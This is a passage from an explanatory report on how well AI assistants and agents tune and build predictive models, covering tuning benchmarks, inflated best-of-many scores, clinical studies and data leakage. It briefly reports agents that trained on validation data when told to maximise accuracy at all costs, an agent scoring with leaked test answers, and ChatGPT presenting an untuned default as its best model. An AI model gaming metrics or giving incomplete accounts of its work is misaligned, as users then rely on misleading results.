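In a chat, the language model can also do the tuning itself. For example, it reads the last score and lowers the learning rate on the guess that this might help. Its training data includes information about which settings usually work, so in theory it could find good ones in very few tries. LLAMBO, a research system from 2024, takes this idea further. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that LLAMBO's prompts contain a description of the data, the allowed settings and all past scores. The language model proposes settings before it has seen any results, then suggests new candidates and estimates how well each would do.

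The most relevant test for spreadsheet users comes from Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, who used eight public tables and repeated each search five times. Their language-model tuner, running on Claude Haiku, started from a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees, which had an average cross-validated accuracy of 88.7%. The table gives the same measure for the best settings that each method had found so far:

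| Settings tried | Random search | TPE | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 87.1% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| 40 | 90.0% | 90.1% | not run |

The language model's first entry is the default, which the researchers scored before the model had made any suggestion. This makes its head start look large. When they gave random search the same default, the language model led by 0.2 points after two tries and trailed by 0.4 after twelve. On held-out test data, its choices were no better than the default.

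Tuning clearly improved results on test data for only one of the eight tables, a dataset about vehicles. Random search raised accuracy there from 73.5% to 82.4%, while Claude Haiku kept proposing settings close to the default and ended at 73.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max found the better range of settings and reached 82.0%, but GPT-5-chat reached only 75.1%. This suggests that some models explore settings better than others, although one dataset is weak evidence.

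Language models look better in *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 tasks from machine-learning research and allows only five tries after a baseline run. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, GPT-5.5 0.305, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113. But the benchmark scores the last try rather than the best. In random search, the last try is no more likely to be the best than any other, and anyone using the method would keep the best of the five. Scoring the best try would raise the agents' results too, but probably by less, so their real lead may be smaller than the reported one. TPE also had very little data to learn from in only five tries.

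Classical tuning methods remain competitive when given longer budgets. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared nine methods that each had 24 hours to tune a small language model, with three runs per method. The error started at about 0.991. TPE reduced it to 0.9768 and random search to 0.9873, while a language model choosing from the same 14 hyperparameters reached only 0.9904. When Claude Opus 4.6 could also edit the training code, it reached 0.9770, effectively a tie with TPE given how much the runs varied. Some of the language-model methods kept proposing settings that ran out of memory. LLAMBO did so in 48% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE, even though LLAMBO's prompt listed the earlier failures.

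At least one result points in the other direction. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model tuner reached an error of 0.9780 on its tenth trial, while TPE reached its best error, 0.9808, on the twenty-second of its thirty trials. This was a single comparison on one configuration.

Combining a language model with a classical search algorithm has worked best so far. Ferreira and colleagues let a classical algorithm run the search and a language model override it on 30% of the trials. With Opus 4.6, this method averaged 0.9739, the best result in the study. Sergazinov and colleagues tested two methods on tabular data. In the first, an agent edited the model's code and kept the changes that helped. After 50 trials it did 0.1% worse than classical tuning, and it cost $20 to $50 per dataset. In the second, the agent wrote a list of alternative components and a TPE search chose among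 them, which did 1.3% better than classical tuning.

Stronger models have come out since most of these experiments, so the language models' results may already be out of date. Either way, an assistant can write a short script that starts from the default settings and uses Optuna to run 40 trials, rather than guessing which settings to use. Users can ask for such a script.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

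Each of these methods keeps the model with the best score. Any score measured on a limited number of rows depends partly on luck, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck.

Suppose the test set has 200 rows and a model's true accuracy, its accuracy over an unlimited number of new cases, is 80%. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

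A single model will therefore usually score between 77% and 83%. Suppose the assistant tries 50 models, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80%. If their errors are independent, the highest score should be about 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 80 + 2.25 × 2.8, which is about 86%. The user sees accuracy rise from roughly 80% to 86%, even though the chosen model is no better than the others.

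In practice the errors are correlated, because every model tends to misclassify the same unusual patients. If the correlation is 0.5, half of the variance is luck that all 50 models share, which moves every score up or down together and gives no model an edge. The other half is luck specific to each model, with a standard deviation of 2.8 × √0.5 = 2.0 points, so the best of 50 should show about 80 + 2.25 × 2.0 = 84.5%.

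| Equally good models tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 85.0% |

Ten tries produce more than two-thirds of the inflation that 50 do. More test rows reduce it a lot, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 5,000 test rows, the best of 50 independent models would score about 81.3%.

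Real candidates are not all equally good. If one model is ten points better than the rest, it will be chosen because it is better, and its score will be only slightly inflated. The danger is greatest when the real differences are small compared with the standard error, which the tuning results above suggest is common on ordinary tables.

Besides inflating the score, the search can end with a worse model than it started with. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001. In about 60% of the rest, the final choice was also the best on test data among the settings that had held the top validation score at some point in the search. In about 10%, it was worse on test data than the default or the first settings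 tried. The problem was more common with 500 rows than with 5,000, and with a single validation set than with repeated cross-validation. It affected flexible methods such as XGBoost more than a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the risk, though the effect levelled off.

### Using the test set once, and nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy, as in the fifty-patient example, is to choose the model on other data and score only that model on the test set. If all 50 models are equally good, the chosen model's expected score on fresh rows is 80%, however many models it beat. With 200 test rows, the score is still uncertain by 2.8 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

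Holding back a test set is expensive when there are only a few hundred rows. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running the entire search several times, with a different part of the data held out each time. For the grid above, it works as follows:

1. The code divides all the rows into five outer folds and holds out the first.
2. On the other four, it runs the complete grid search, with its own five inner folds. This takes 180 fits, plus one to train the winner.
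3. It scores that winner on the outer fold, which played no part in the search.
4. It repeats this for the other four outer folds and averages the five scores.

This takes 5 × 181 = 905 fits. One more search on all the data, to get a model for actual use, brings the total to 1,086. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 22 minutes, far beyond the shorter sandbox limits, so the assistant would have to split up the job or use a smaller grid. The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of settings, rather than the accuracy of one particular model. The five searches may well pick different settings, but if their scores are similar, the settings probably don't matter much.

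A long chat can undo both remedies. Suppose a user asks for an improvement ten times. In each reply, the assistant tunes a model by cross-validation on the training rows and reports its accuracy on the same 200 test rows. An expert reading the code of any one reply would find no mistake. But the user then keeps the model with the highest score, which means they have used the test set to choose a model. If all ten models have a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score should be 83% to 84%. The assistant makes this overestimate worse if it uses earlier test scores to decide what to try next.

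Requests that don't sound like tuning can also count as tuning. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats preprocessing choices as hyperparameters, so "try it without the outliers" and "fill the gaps with the median instead" are two more tries if the user keeps whichever scores higher. Repeating nested cross-validation after every request has the same problem, because the user can still pick the best of ten nested scores. A new random split doesn't give a clean test either, because the rows in the new test set have already influenced which model the user prefers. A user who tries several splits can also end up keeping the one that scored highest by chance.

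Users can ask for improvements as often as they like if the assistant compares the versions by cross-validation and doesn't use the test rows until the user has finished choosing. Once test scores have influenced the choices, only new data, such as records from next month's patients, can give an unbiased result.

### Gaps measured in machine-learning agents

Researchers have measured how much trusting validation scores hurts results, mostly in agents that work unattended for a day or more. They usually use MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent never sees the test scores, so it must use its own validation scores to choose which model to submit. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that such scores were only 72.2% accurate as a guide to test performance.

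*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared search strategies on this benchmark. The agents had often built a better model than the one they submitted. Picking each agent's submission by its hidden test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to the follow-up paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

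In the follow-up, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also looked for the cause. When agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, they beat 56.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so the extra two days did not help. The researchers then fixed one split for the whole run, hid its labels and did the scoring outside the agent's control. The figures rose to 71.8% and 76.0%. Choosing the final model on a set the search had not used made little further difference, which suggests that the agents had not memorised the validation data. The researchers instead blame inconsistent evaluation, including lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores.

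In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared several ways of organising a 24-hour search. The figures below are the average percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

| How the agent searched | Model it chose | Best model it had built | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Always refine the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
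| Always refine the best attempt so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Balance good attempts with neglected ones | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts, keep the best | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Independent attempts produced models about as good as those from the continuous session, but the agent was much worse at picking the best one. This is probably because each attempt made its own validation split, so the scores weren't comparable, though Brilliantov and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. If they are right, chat users who open five new conversations with the same file and keep the model with the highest score may also be comparing scores from different validation sets.

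Telling the agent to validate carefully had an uncertain effect. In a 12-hour version of the experiment, strict guidelines in the prompt reduced the gap for independent attempts from 5.4 points to 3.8, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Giving all attempts a shared starting point with one validation method cut the gap to 2.0 points, but it also made the attempts worse, and the submitted models were no better.

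Results with larger validation sets are more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents reuse the same validation set for up to several hundred rounds on eight tasks, and the validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. In a variant, the agents learned only whether each model beat the previous best. They did at least as well, and their validation and held-out scores differed by 0 to 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks. The researchers argue that the scores stayed close because successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent could usually match a result from a 32-token description (roughly two dozen words), which is too short to include many quirks of particular validation rows.

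The same agents overfitted badly under other instructions. When the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs", some trained on that data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. A user who tells a chat assistant to "get the accuracy as high as you can" is giving a milder version of that instruction, and the assistant usually has access to the whole file.

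The validation sets for these tasks also had at least 5,000 examples each, far more than most users' files. For the yes-or-no variant, Bertran and colleagues prove a limit on how much a validation score can differ from the true score. With 5,000 rows, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the simplest version of the limit is 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 200 validation rows, the same formula gives a limit of more than 23 points.

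## How good are the models it builds?

An assistant can score its own model too highly, so the most useful tests withhold the correct answers from it. In *Large language models streamline automated machine learning for clinical studies* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Han and colleagues tested the August and September 2023 versions of ChatGPT, which used GPT-4, in this way. They uploaded data from four published medical studies, withheld the test patients' outcomes, and scored ChatGPT's predictions themselves. Those versions are now three years old, so the results are only a baseline for today's assistants.

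### Four clinical datasets

The four tasks were to detect metastatic disease in patients with rare hormone-producing tumours; cancer or advanced precancerous changes in the oesophagus; hereditary hearing loss from gene variants; and cardiac amyloidosis, in which protein builds up in the heart.

The researchers opened a new chat for each dataset. They described the medical background, specified the training and test patients, and asked for a file with a yes-or-no prediction and a probability for every test patient. They wanted the most accurate results but did not suggest a method. Each analysis took less than five minutes.

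For comparison, the paper's first author, a data scientist with five years of machine-learning experience, rebuilt the best model from each original study and optimised it. The table shows the AUROC of each version on the test patients. The p-values compare ChatGPT's models with the data scientist's, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

| Condition | Training / test patients | Test patients with it | Original study | Data scientist | ChatGPT | p-value |
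|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastatic tumour | 493 / 295 | 19% | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.464 |
| Oesophageal cancer | 7,899 / 6,698 | 2% | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.496 |
| Hearing loss | 1,209 / 569 | 77% | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.624 |
| Cardiac amyloidosis | 1,712 / 430 | 50% | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.539 |

The researchers also compared accuracy, F1-score, sensitivity and specificity. The lowest of all twenty p-values was 0.072, for sensitivity on the hearing-loss data. ChatGPT's model detected 83.4% of cases in that data, compared with 86.9% for the data scientist's model.

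The lack of significant differences doesn't rule out a small difference between the models, because only about 56 of the 295 test patients with tumours had metastatic disease and the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's AUROC ran from 0.917 to 0.974. A large difference is unlikely, since the scores were close on all four datasets.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also emphasise that ChatGPT's models often beat the published ones. But the data scientist's models had a higher AUROC than the published ones on all four datasets, so much of the improvement may come from differences in how the researchers prepared or split the data. The comparison with doctors is more impressive. On the tumour data, ChatGPT's model had an AUROC of 0.949, while twelve specialists averaged 0.710 and the best of them reached 0.815.

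### No tuning on any dataset

ChatGPT got these results without tuning. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Streamline Automated Machine Learning for Clinical Studies* (2023), reproduces the four chats, and in each ChatGPT confirmed that it had not run a grid search.

The Methods section of the published paper lists the settings. For the tumour and oesophageal data, ChatGPT used gradient boosting with 100 trees, a maximum depth of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all scikit-learn defaults. For hearing loss, it used a random forest with the default 100 trees. It clearly departed from the defaults only for the heart data, where it used a random forest with 1,000 trees. The data scientist ran grid searches with cross-validation on at least three of the four datasets.

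The paper's Discussion, by contrast, credits ChatGPT with protecting its models against overfitting through regularisation (limits on a model's complexity), "model selection based on validation", and a preference for simpler models. But according to the Methods, ChatGPT used no validation data and no specific regularisation for the tumour and oesophageal models. It cross-validated its random forest for hearing loss but had no second model to compare it with. For the heart data, the Methods describe five-fold cross-validation, but ChatGPT told the researchers in the chat that it had not set aside any validation data. In the chats, it never trained two kinds of model and kept the better one.

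The researchers also praise ChatGPT's handling of missing values in the hearing-loss data as an example of the value of specialist knowledge. ChatGPT filled them with zeros, meaning that the patient did not have the gene variant, whereas the data scientist used the median. But only one value was missing, and 98.2% of the values in the training data were zeros, so the median was almost certainly zero as well.

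The simplest explanation for the close results is that tree-based models with default settings work well on tidy medical tables. This fits the experiment on eight public tables described earlier, in which tuning clearly helped on only one. It helps people who can't tune a model themselves, but it also means that the study didn't test whether ChatGPT could tune one. Users may also not realise that a model hasn't been tuned. The researchers had asked for ChatGPT's "best model", but it didn't describe its oesophageal model as "an initial model" that would benefit from tuning until they asked about the settings.

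### High accuracy, but half the cancers missed

ChatGPT's oesophageal model had an accuracy of 98.5% but a sensitivity of only 45.7%, so it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

Class imbalance explains the contrast. According to the paper, 2% of the 6,698 people in the test set were ill. That is about 134 people, which would mean ChatGPT's model missed about 73 cases. The original study, *Machine learning-based automated sponge cytology for screening of oesophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, by Gao, Xin and colleagues, gives more exact figures, which imply about 127 cases, of which the model missed 69. The approximate counts below follow from the percentages in the two papers.

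| Model | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "healthy" | 0 | 127 | 0 | 98.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58 | 69 | 31 | 98.5% |
| Data scientist | 63 | 64 | 29 | 98.6% |
| Original study | 120 | 7 | 532 | 92.0% |

The original model is by far the most useful for screening, but it has the lowest accuracy in the table. A user choosing by accuracy alone would reject it for a model that detects no cases. The original model would send 652 people for an endoscopy (a camera examination of the oesophagus), and 120 of them would have cancer or advanced precancerous changes. The other 90% of participants would avoid the procedure.

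The data scientist's version had almost the same problem, with a sensitivity of 49.7%. The comparison therefore found no significant difference between the two, but neither would be acceptable for screening at the reported threshold, so matching the expert's model was not enough to make the other one suitable.

ChatGPT's model was good at ranking people by risk. Its AUROC of 0.979 was higher than the original study's 0.960, so the missed cases are mainly due to the decision threshold. According to the paper, the researchers chose thresholds by Youden's criterion, which picks the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The reported values add up to 1.452 (0.457 + 0.995) for ChatGPT's model and 1.864 (0.945 + 0.919) for the original study's.

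A sum of 1.452 can't be the highest possible for a model with an AUROC of 0.979. Let J be the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1 at any threshold. Sensitivity can then never exceed J plus the false-positive rate, and it can't exceed 1 either. The AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate, so these two limits give

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2.

With an AUROC of 0.979, Youden's J must be at least 0.795. Since specificity is at most 1, sensitivity at the Youden threshold must be at least 79.5%. The same calculation gives at least 79% for the data scientist's model. Neither reported sensitivity is therefore consistent with the Youden rule if the researchers applied it to the test patients.

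The thresholds may have been chosen on the training data, where an overfitted model separates the ill from the healthy better than it does on new data. ChatGPT did choose its own threshold that way, at about 0.1, and said so when asked. The prompt may also have contributed. It specified the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity "while getting the best accuracy", and these aims conflict when only 2% of people are ill, because accuracy is then highest at a threshold that flags few people.

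### Hip fractures and the same AUROC

The 2026 hip-fracture study described earlier has a similar problem. Shuchami and colleagues used a newer model, o3, with the AutoML package TPOT. The automated model, a majority vote of three algorithms, almost matched the AUROC of the best manual model, which used XGBoost. The reported percentages correspond to a test set of 186 patients who died within a year and 335 who survived.

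| | XGBoost, built by hand | o3 with TPOT |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 72.6% |
| Deaths identified | 109 of 186 (58.6%) | 165 of 186 (88.7%) |
| Survivors wrongly flagged | 32 of 335 (9.6%) | 122 of 335 (36.4%) |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| F1-score | 0.667 | 0.698 |

The abstract describes the automated model as having "slightly lower precision", but the gap is almost 20 percentage points. The automated model finds 56 more of the patients who will die, but it also raises 90 more false alarms. This may well be worthwhile if an alarm leads to an extra check-up, but it may not be if it leads to a distressing conversation about end-of-life care. The hospital could probably get a similar trade-off from the manual model by lowering its threshold, because the two models rank patients about equally well.

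Shuchami and colleagues repeated the comparison with artificially balanced training data, but the reported results for the automated model contain an error. Its false-positive rate (12.9%) and true-negative rate (83.3%) add up to 96.2%, when they should add up to 100%.

The study also shows less about unaided users than its conclusions suggest. The researchers want to help clinicians without technical skills, but they designed the prompt to replicate their own analysis and chose TPOT themselves. A doctor who just asked ChatGPT to predict which patients would die might have got a different model.

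### Against teams of researchers

*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with teams that had entered three research competitions about pregnancy. Each model wrote a complete Python or R script from a prompt, and the researchers ran the script without correcting its mistakes. This was harder than normal use, because a data-analysis assistant can read an error message and try again.

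Four of the eight models produced no working code. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, completed seven of its eight scripts. The table compares the best result from any language model with the human teams' results. The first two tasks use root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Best language model | Median team | Best team |
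|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of pregnancy from a blood sample (error in weeks) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Stage of pregnancy from the placenta (error in weeks) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Premature birth (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Very premature birth (AUROC) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

On three of the tasks, the best language model did about as well as the median team. But on premature birth, both had nearly useless models, since an AUROC of 0.57 is close to chance. The best team reached 0.92 on very premature birth, which shows that a much better model was possible.

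The teams had some advantages. On the two birth tasks, they could use extra patient information, including samples taken at different times. On every task except the placenta one, they could also get feedback from the test set before choosing a final entry. Neither side had such feedback on the placenta task, and the language model won with ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. The best team used several stages of random forests, which took much longer to run.

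### Benchmark results in late 2026

The largest body of evidence comes from tests of unattended agents on the 75 Kaggle competitions described earlier, which OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) collected. The main score is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won at least a bronze medal. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%.

The first three results below come from the public leaderboard for Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues' *MLE-Bench* (2024). The last comes from *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents a system built by Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab.

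| Date | Agent | Medals in all 75 competitions | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 17.1% | 24 hours |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 35.1% | 12 hours |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | 70.2% | 24 hours |

The medal rate has roughly quadrupled in two years. One agent on the leaderboard, Disarray, scored even higher, at 77.8%, but its developers acknowledge that it used leaked test answers. Several of the competitions have such leaks. In one, about requests for free pizza, a column with the giver's username reveals which requests succeeded.

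Many researchers use Lite, a cheaper version of the benchmark with 22 of the easier competitions. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won medals in 17 of them (77.3%), with 12 hours for each competition. Results also depend on the software around the language model. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that the same small model won medals in 47.0% of the Lite competitions with the researchers' own software and 36.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A language model that does well on this benchmark therefore may not perform as well in a chat product.

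Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) compared ways of running an agent on 17 competitions, with three runs of each. Nine of the competitions produced no medals, and one produced 17 of the 31 golds. One method won gold in 11.8% of its runs and another in 5.9%. But the second submitted a valid entry 96.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the first, and on average it finished 10.4 percentile points higher on the human leaderboard. For someone who needs one working model, the second method is probably the better choice.

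Most of these competitions also differ from a chat about a spreadsheet, since only four of the 22 Lite competitions use ordinary tables and the others mostly involve images, text or sound. In two of the four, the top score is so close to the median that a tiny improvement can turn an average result into a medal. The recommended computer has 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and a graphics processor. The agent can use it for a full day, whereas ChatGPT took less than five minutes on each of the clinical datasets.

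Specialised work is still difficult for agents. *ReX-MLE* tests them on 20 medical-imaging challenges, which require long training runs and specialist image preparation. It describes current agents as ineffective on such problems.

Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (November 2026) tested 71 models on the same 43 questions. GPT-4o, from November 2024, answered 20 correctly, while four models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, answered all 43 correctly. On five questions designed as statistical traps, OpenAI's models improved from no correct answers to five. Plotly sells data-analysis software and wrote the test, and answering a question about a dataset is a smaller task than building a predictive model. Still, the results suggest that today's assistants make fewer basic errors than those in the clinical studies.

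### The same request twice

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues repeated their clinical prompts in new chats on three consecutive days and got the same findings each time. The only variation came when computing resources were limited, when ChatGPT recommended one model but temporarily used another. Default settings make such consistency easier to achieve because they leave fewer choices to vary.

Sarwal and colleagues found more variation when they gave o3-mini-high the same prompts three more times. It completed the same share of tasks, but its models' accuracy changed because it chose different algorithms or tuning methods. The first result matched the average of the repeats on five of the seven tasks it had originally completed, was better on one, and was worse on one.

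The most alarming results come from *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), in which Perrett, Elliott and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 model the same prompt 20 times. The task was to estimate the effect of a treatment rather than to make predictions. Each script the model wrote had to analyse 7,700 simulated datasets that the model had no access to, under the rules of a 2016 competition for statisticians.

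| Outcome | Scripts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Crashed | 3 |
| Ran, but with extremely large errors | 5 |
| Ran, with results in between | 4 |
| Ran, with errors similar to those of mid-ranking experts | 8 |

A chat assistant would probably have repaired the three crashes. The five scripts with extreme errors are more worrying because they ran normally. In two of them, the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations, which almost anyone would notice. In another it was about three standard deviations, which is still huge, but a user could mistake the result for a real finding.

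All eight of the better scripts used a ready-made R package for the difficult part of the analysis. In the five worst, the model tried to program the statistical method itself. This suggests assistants should be more reliable on ordinary prediction tasks, since they usually train models with packages such as scikit-learn. They still write their own code to merge files, build features and clean data, and mistakes in that code can vary from one chat to the next.

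### What tidy data leave untested

In all of these studies, before the language model started, people had already decided what to predict, collected the outcomes and worked out which patients belonged in the data. In the clinical and pregnancy studies, they also told the model which rows to train on and which to test on. A typical user has one spreadsheet, a vague question and no outcomes held back to check the predictions against.

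The data were also unusually clean. The pregnancy datasets had no missing values, and the language models worked with only one sample per patient. The hip-fracture study used hospital records that staff had already organised, and included only patients with complete clinical data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that their data were "well-curated" and that ChatGPT's performance on messier hospital records is unknown.

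Even the curated files caused some trouble. In the oesophageal data, ChatGPT recognised a column called "No." as an identifier and removed it, but kept another, "CheckID". When some of the values in "CheckID" could not be converted to numbers, ChatGPT suggested replacing them with a placeholder such as the column's median, then made its predictions. If the column was an identifier, as its name suggests, it had no medical meaning and should not have been in the model.

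A test set can also differ from the people the model will be used on. The tumour study dealt with this fairly well, because many of its test patients came from countries that were not in the training data. But in the heart data, half of the patients had cardiac amyloidosis, because the original researchers had selected similar numbers with and without it. ChatGPT's model had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 88.4%, so about 89% of its alarms in the test set were correct. If a hospital used it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease, it would find about 90 of them and raise about 1,150 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The AUROC could still be 0.954, since it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

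A language model may have seen public data, or articles about them, during training, which is another reason to doubt results on such data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues could not rule this out for the hearing-loss and heart studies, both published in 2021. Kaggle competitions have the same problem, since people often post their solutions online. A company's customer records or a clinic's patient files are less likely to have been in the training data, so the assistant has to work out what the columns mean from the file and what the user tells it.

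## Which mistakes leave no error message?

Most statistical mistakes don't stop the analysis. Python raises an error when it cannot run a line of code, such as when a column holds text where the algorithm needs numbers. It does not check whether a hospital would know a column's value when it needs the prediction, or whether two rows describe the same patient. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, calls such mistakes methodology bugs and notes that they tend to inflate the score instead of producing obviously wrong output.

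Holding back a test set doesn't solve the problem, because the test rows come from the same file and share its flaws. In the fifty-patient example, the column for the ward of the second stay would have revealed the outcome in both the training and test sets.

### Preprocessing before the split

An assistant may rescale columns, fill in missing values or select features before it splits the data, which lets the test rows influence training. This is often harmless. If the average age is 61.2 among the training patients and 61.4 among all patients, rescaling with the average for all patients hardly changes anything, and an average age contains no information about who came back to hospital.

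Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of leakage in 600 paired comparisons. Both halves of each pair used the same data, split and type of model, but one was done correctly and the other had a single kind of leakage. Rescaling the data using all the rows, including the test rows, changed the AUROC by an average of −0.0001, and filling gaps with the median of all the rows changed it by −0.001. ChatGPT's neural-network code for the house prices rescaled the data before splitting it, so this mistake probably did little damage.

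Steps that use the target are more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's file includes postcodes, with about five patients in each. Target encoding replaces each postcode with the share of its patients who returned. If the code calculates those shares before the split, a test patient's own outcome makes up about a fifth of the number the model uses to predict that outcome. Sharma tried this with random categories that had no connection to the outcome, and the AUROC still rose by 0.024 on average and by 0.098 on one dataset. For logistic regression, the rise was 0.059 with two rows per category and 0.006 with fifty.

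Using the test rows to help choose the 25 most promising columns added 0.019, but Sharma had first padded each dataset with at least 150 columns of random numbers. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran similar comparisons on up to 2,047 datasets and found almost no effect in ordinary tables, but a rise of 0.018 in tables with many columns relative to their number of rows. This mistake therefore matters much more for a laboratory with thousands of gene measurements than for a shop with 20 columns of data.

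SMOTE, which creates artificial patients, should also run after the split. If it runs earlier, an artificial patient in the training set may be a blend of two real ones, one of whom is in the test set. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes earlier studies that found that this mistake inflated scores in data on births and credit-card fraud.

### Duplicate rows and returning patients

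When test rows also appear in the training set, the test partly measures memorisation. When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training set, the AUROC rose by 0.026 for random forests but only 0.007 for logistic regression. Deep trees can memorise individual patients much more easily than logistic regression can.

The same thing can happen without any identical rows if one patient's admissions end up on both sides of the split. The model may match her by her age, postcode and rare diagnosis, and "predict" her return because she returned before. It would not have this advantage with a new patient.

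*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a published study in which researchers filmed six people making gestures at a rescue drone. They trained a system on 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and reported about 99% accuracy. If the video frames were split at random, all six people would appear in both the training and test data. The test would then show that the system can recognise those six people's gestures, but a rescue drone needs to recognise strangers' gestures. Six AI models identified this flaw when Varga gave them the gesture paper and asked about data leakage.

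The effect varies a lot with the method. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways of detecting false answers from language models, using several questions about each scientist. Splitting the data by question instead of by scientist raised one method's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.904, but another's only from 0.908 to 0.917. A second difference in how the researchers ran the test may partly explain the larger rise. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) treats a big gap of this kind as a warning sign and recommends keeping all of a patient's records, or even a whole family's, on the same side of the split.

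### Columns recorded after the outcome

Hospitals assign diagnostic codes for billing, and staff finalise them only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only these codes to train models to predict which patients would die in hospital. Across 422,534 admissions, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that also used much richer records. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and a palliative care consultation. A doctor who wants a prediction on a patient's first day doesn't have these codes yet.

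Some leaks are harder to recognise. The code for a minor corneal injury was the 17th most important feature in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians have time to record such details when a patient is stable, so the code is a sign that the patient is doing well. Someone checking the columns for leaks would probably miss it.

The score may not look suspicious either. In *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), late laboratory results, procedures and length of stay raised the AUROC by only 0.07 on data from the same hospital, but they raised the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of alarms are correct at each level of sensitivity, and it responds more strongly when the outcome is rare.

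### Future data predicting the past

Suppose a shop wants to forecast its daily sales, and the assistant splits two years of data at random. The training set contains 3 June and 5 June, and the test set contains 4 June. The model can do well on 4 June by guessing a figure between the sales on the other two days. But when the shop forecasts tomorrow's sales, it won't have sales from the day after.

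A harmless-sounding feature can cause the same problem. If the code calculates "this store's average monthly sales" from the whole file, the prediction for January uses sales from the following December.

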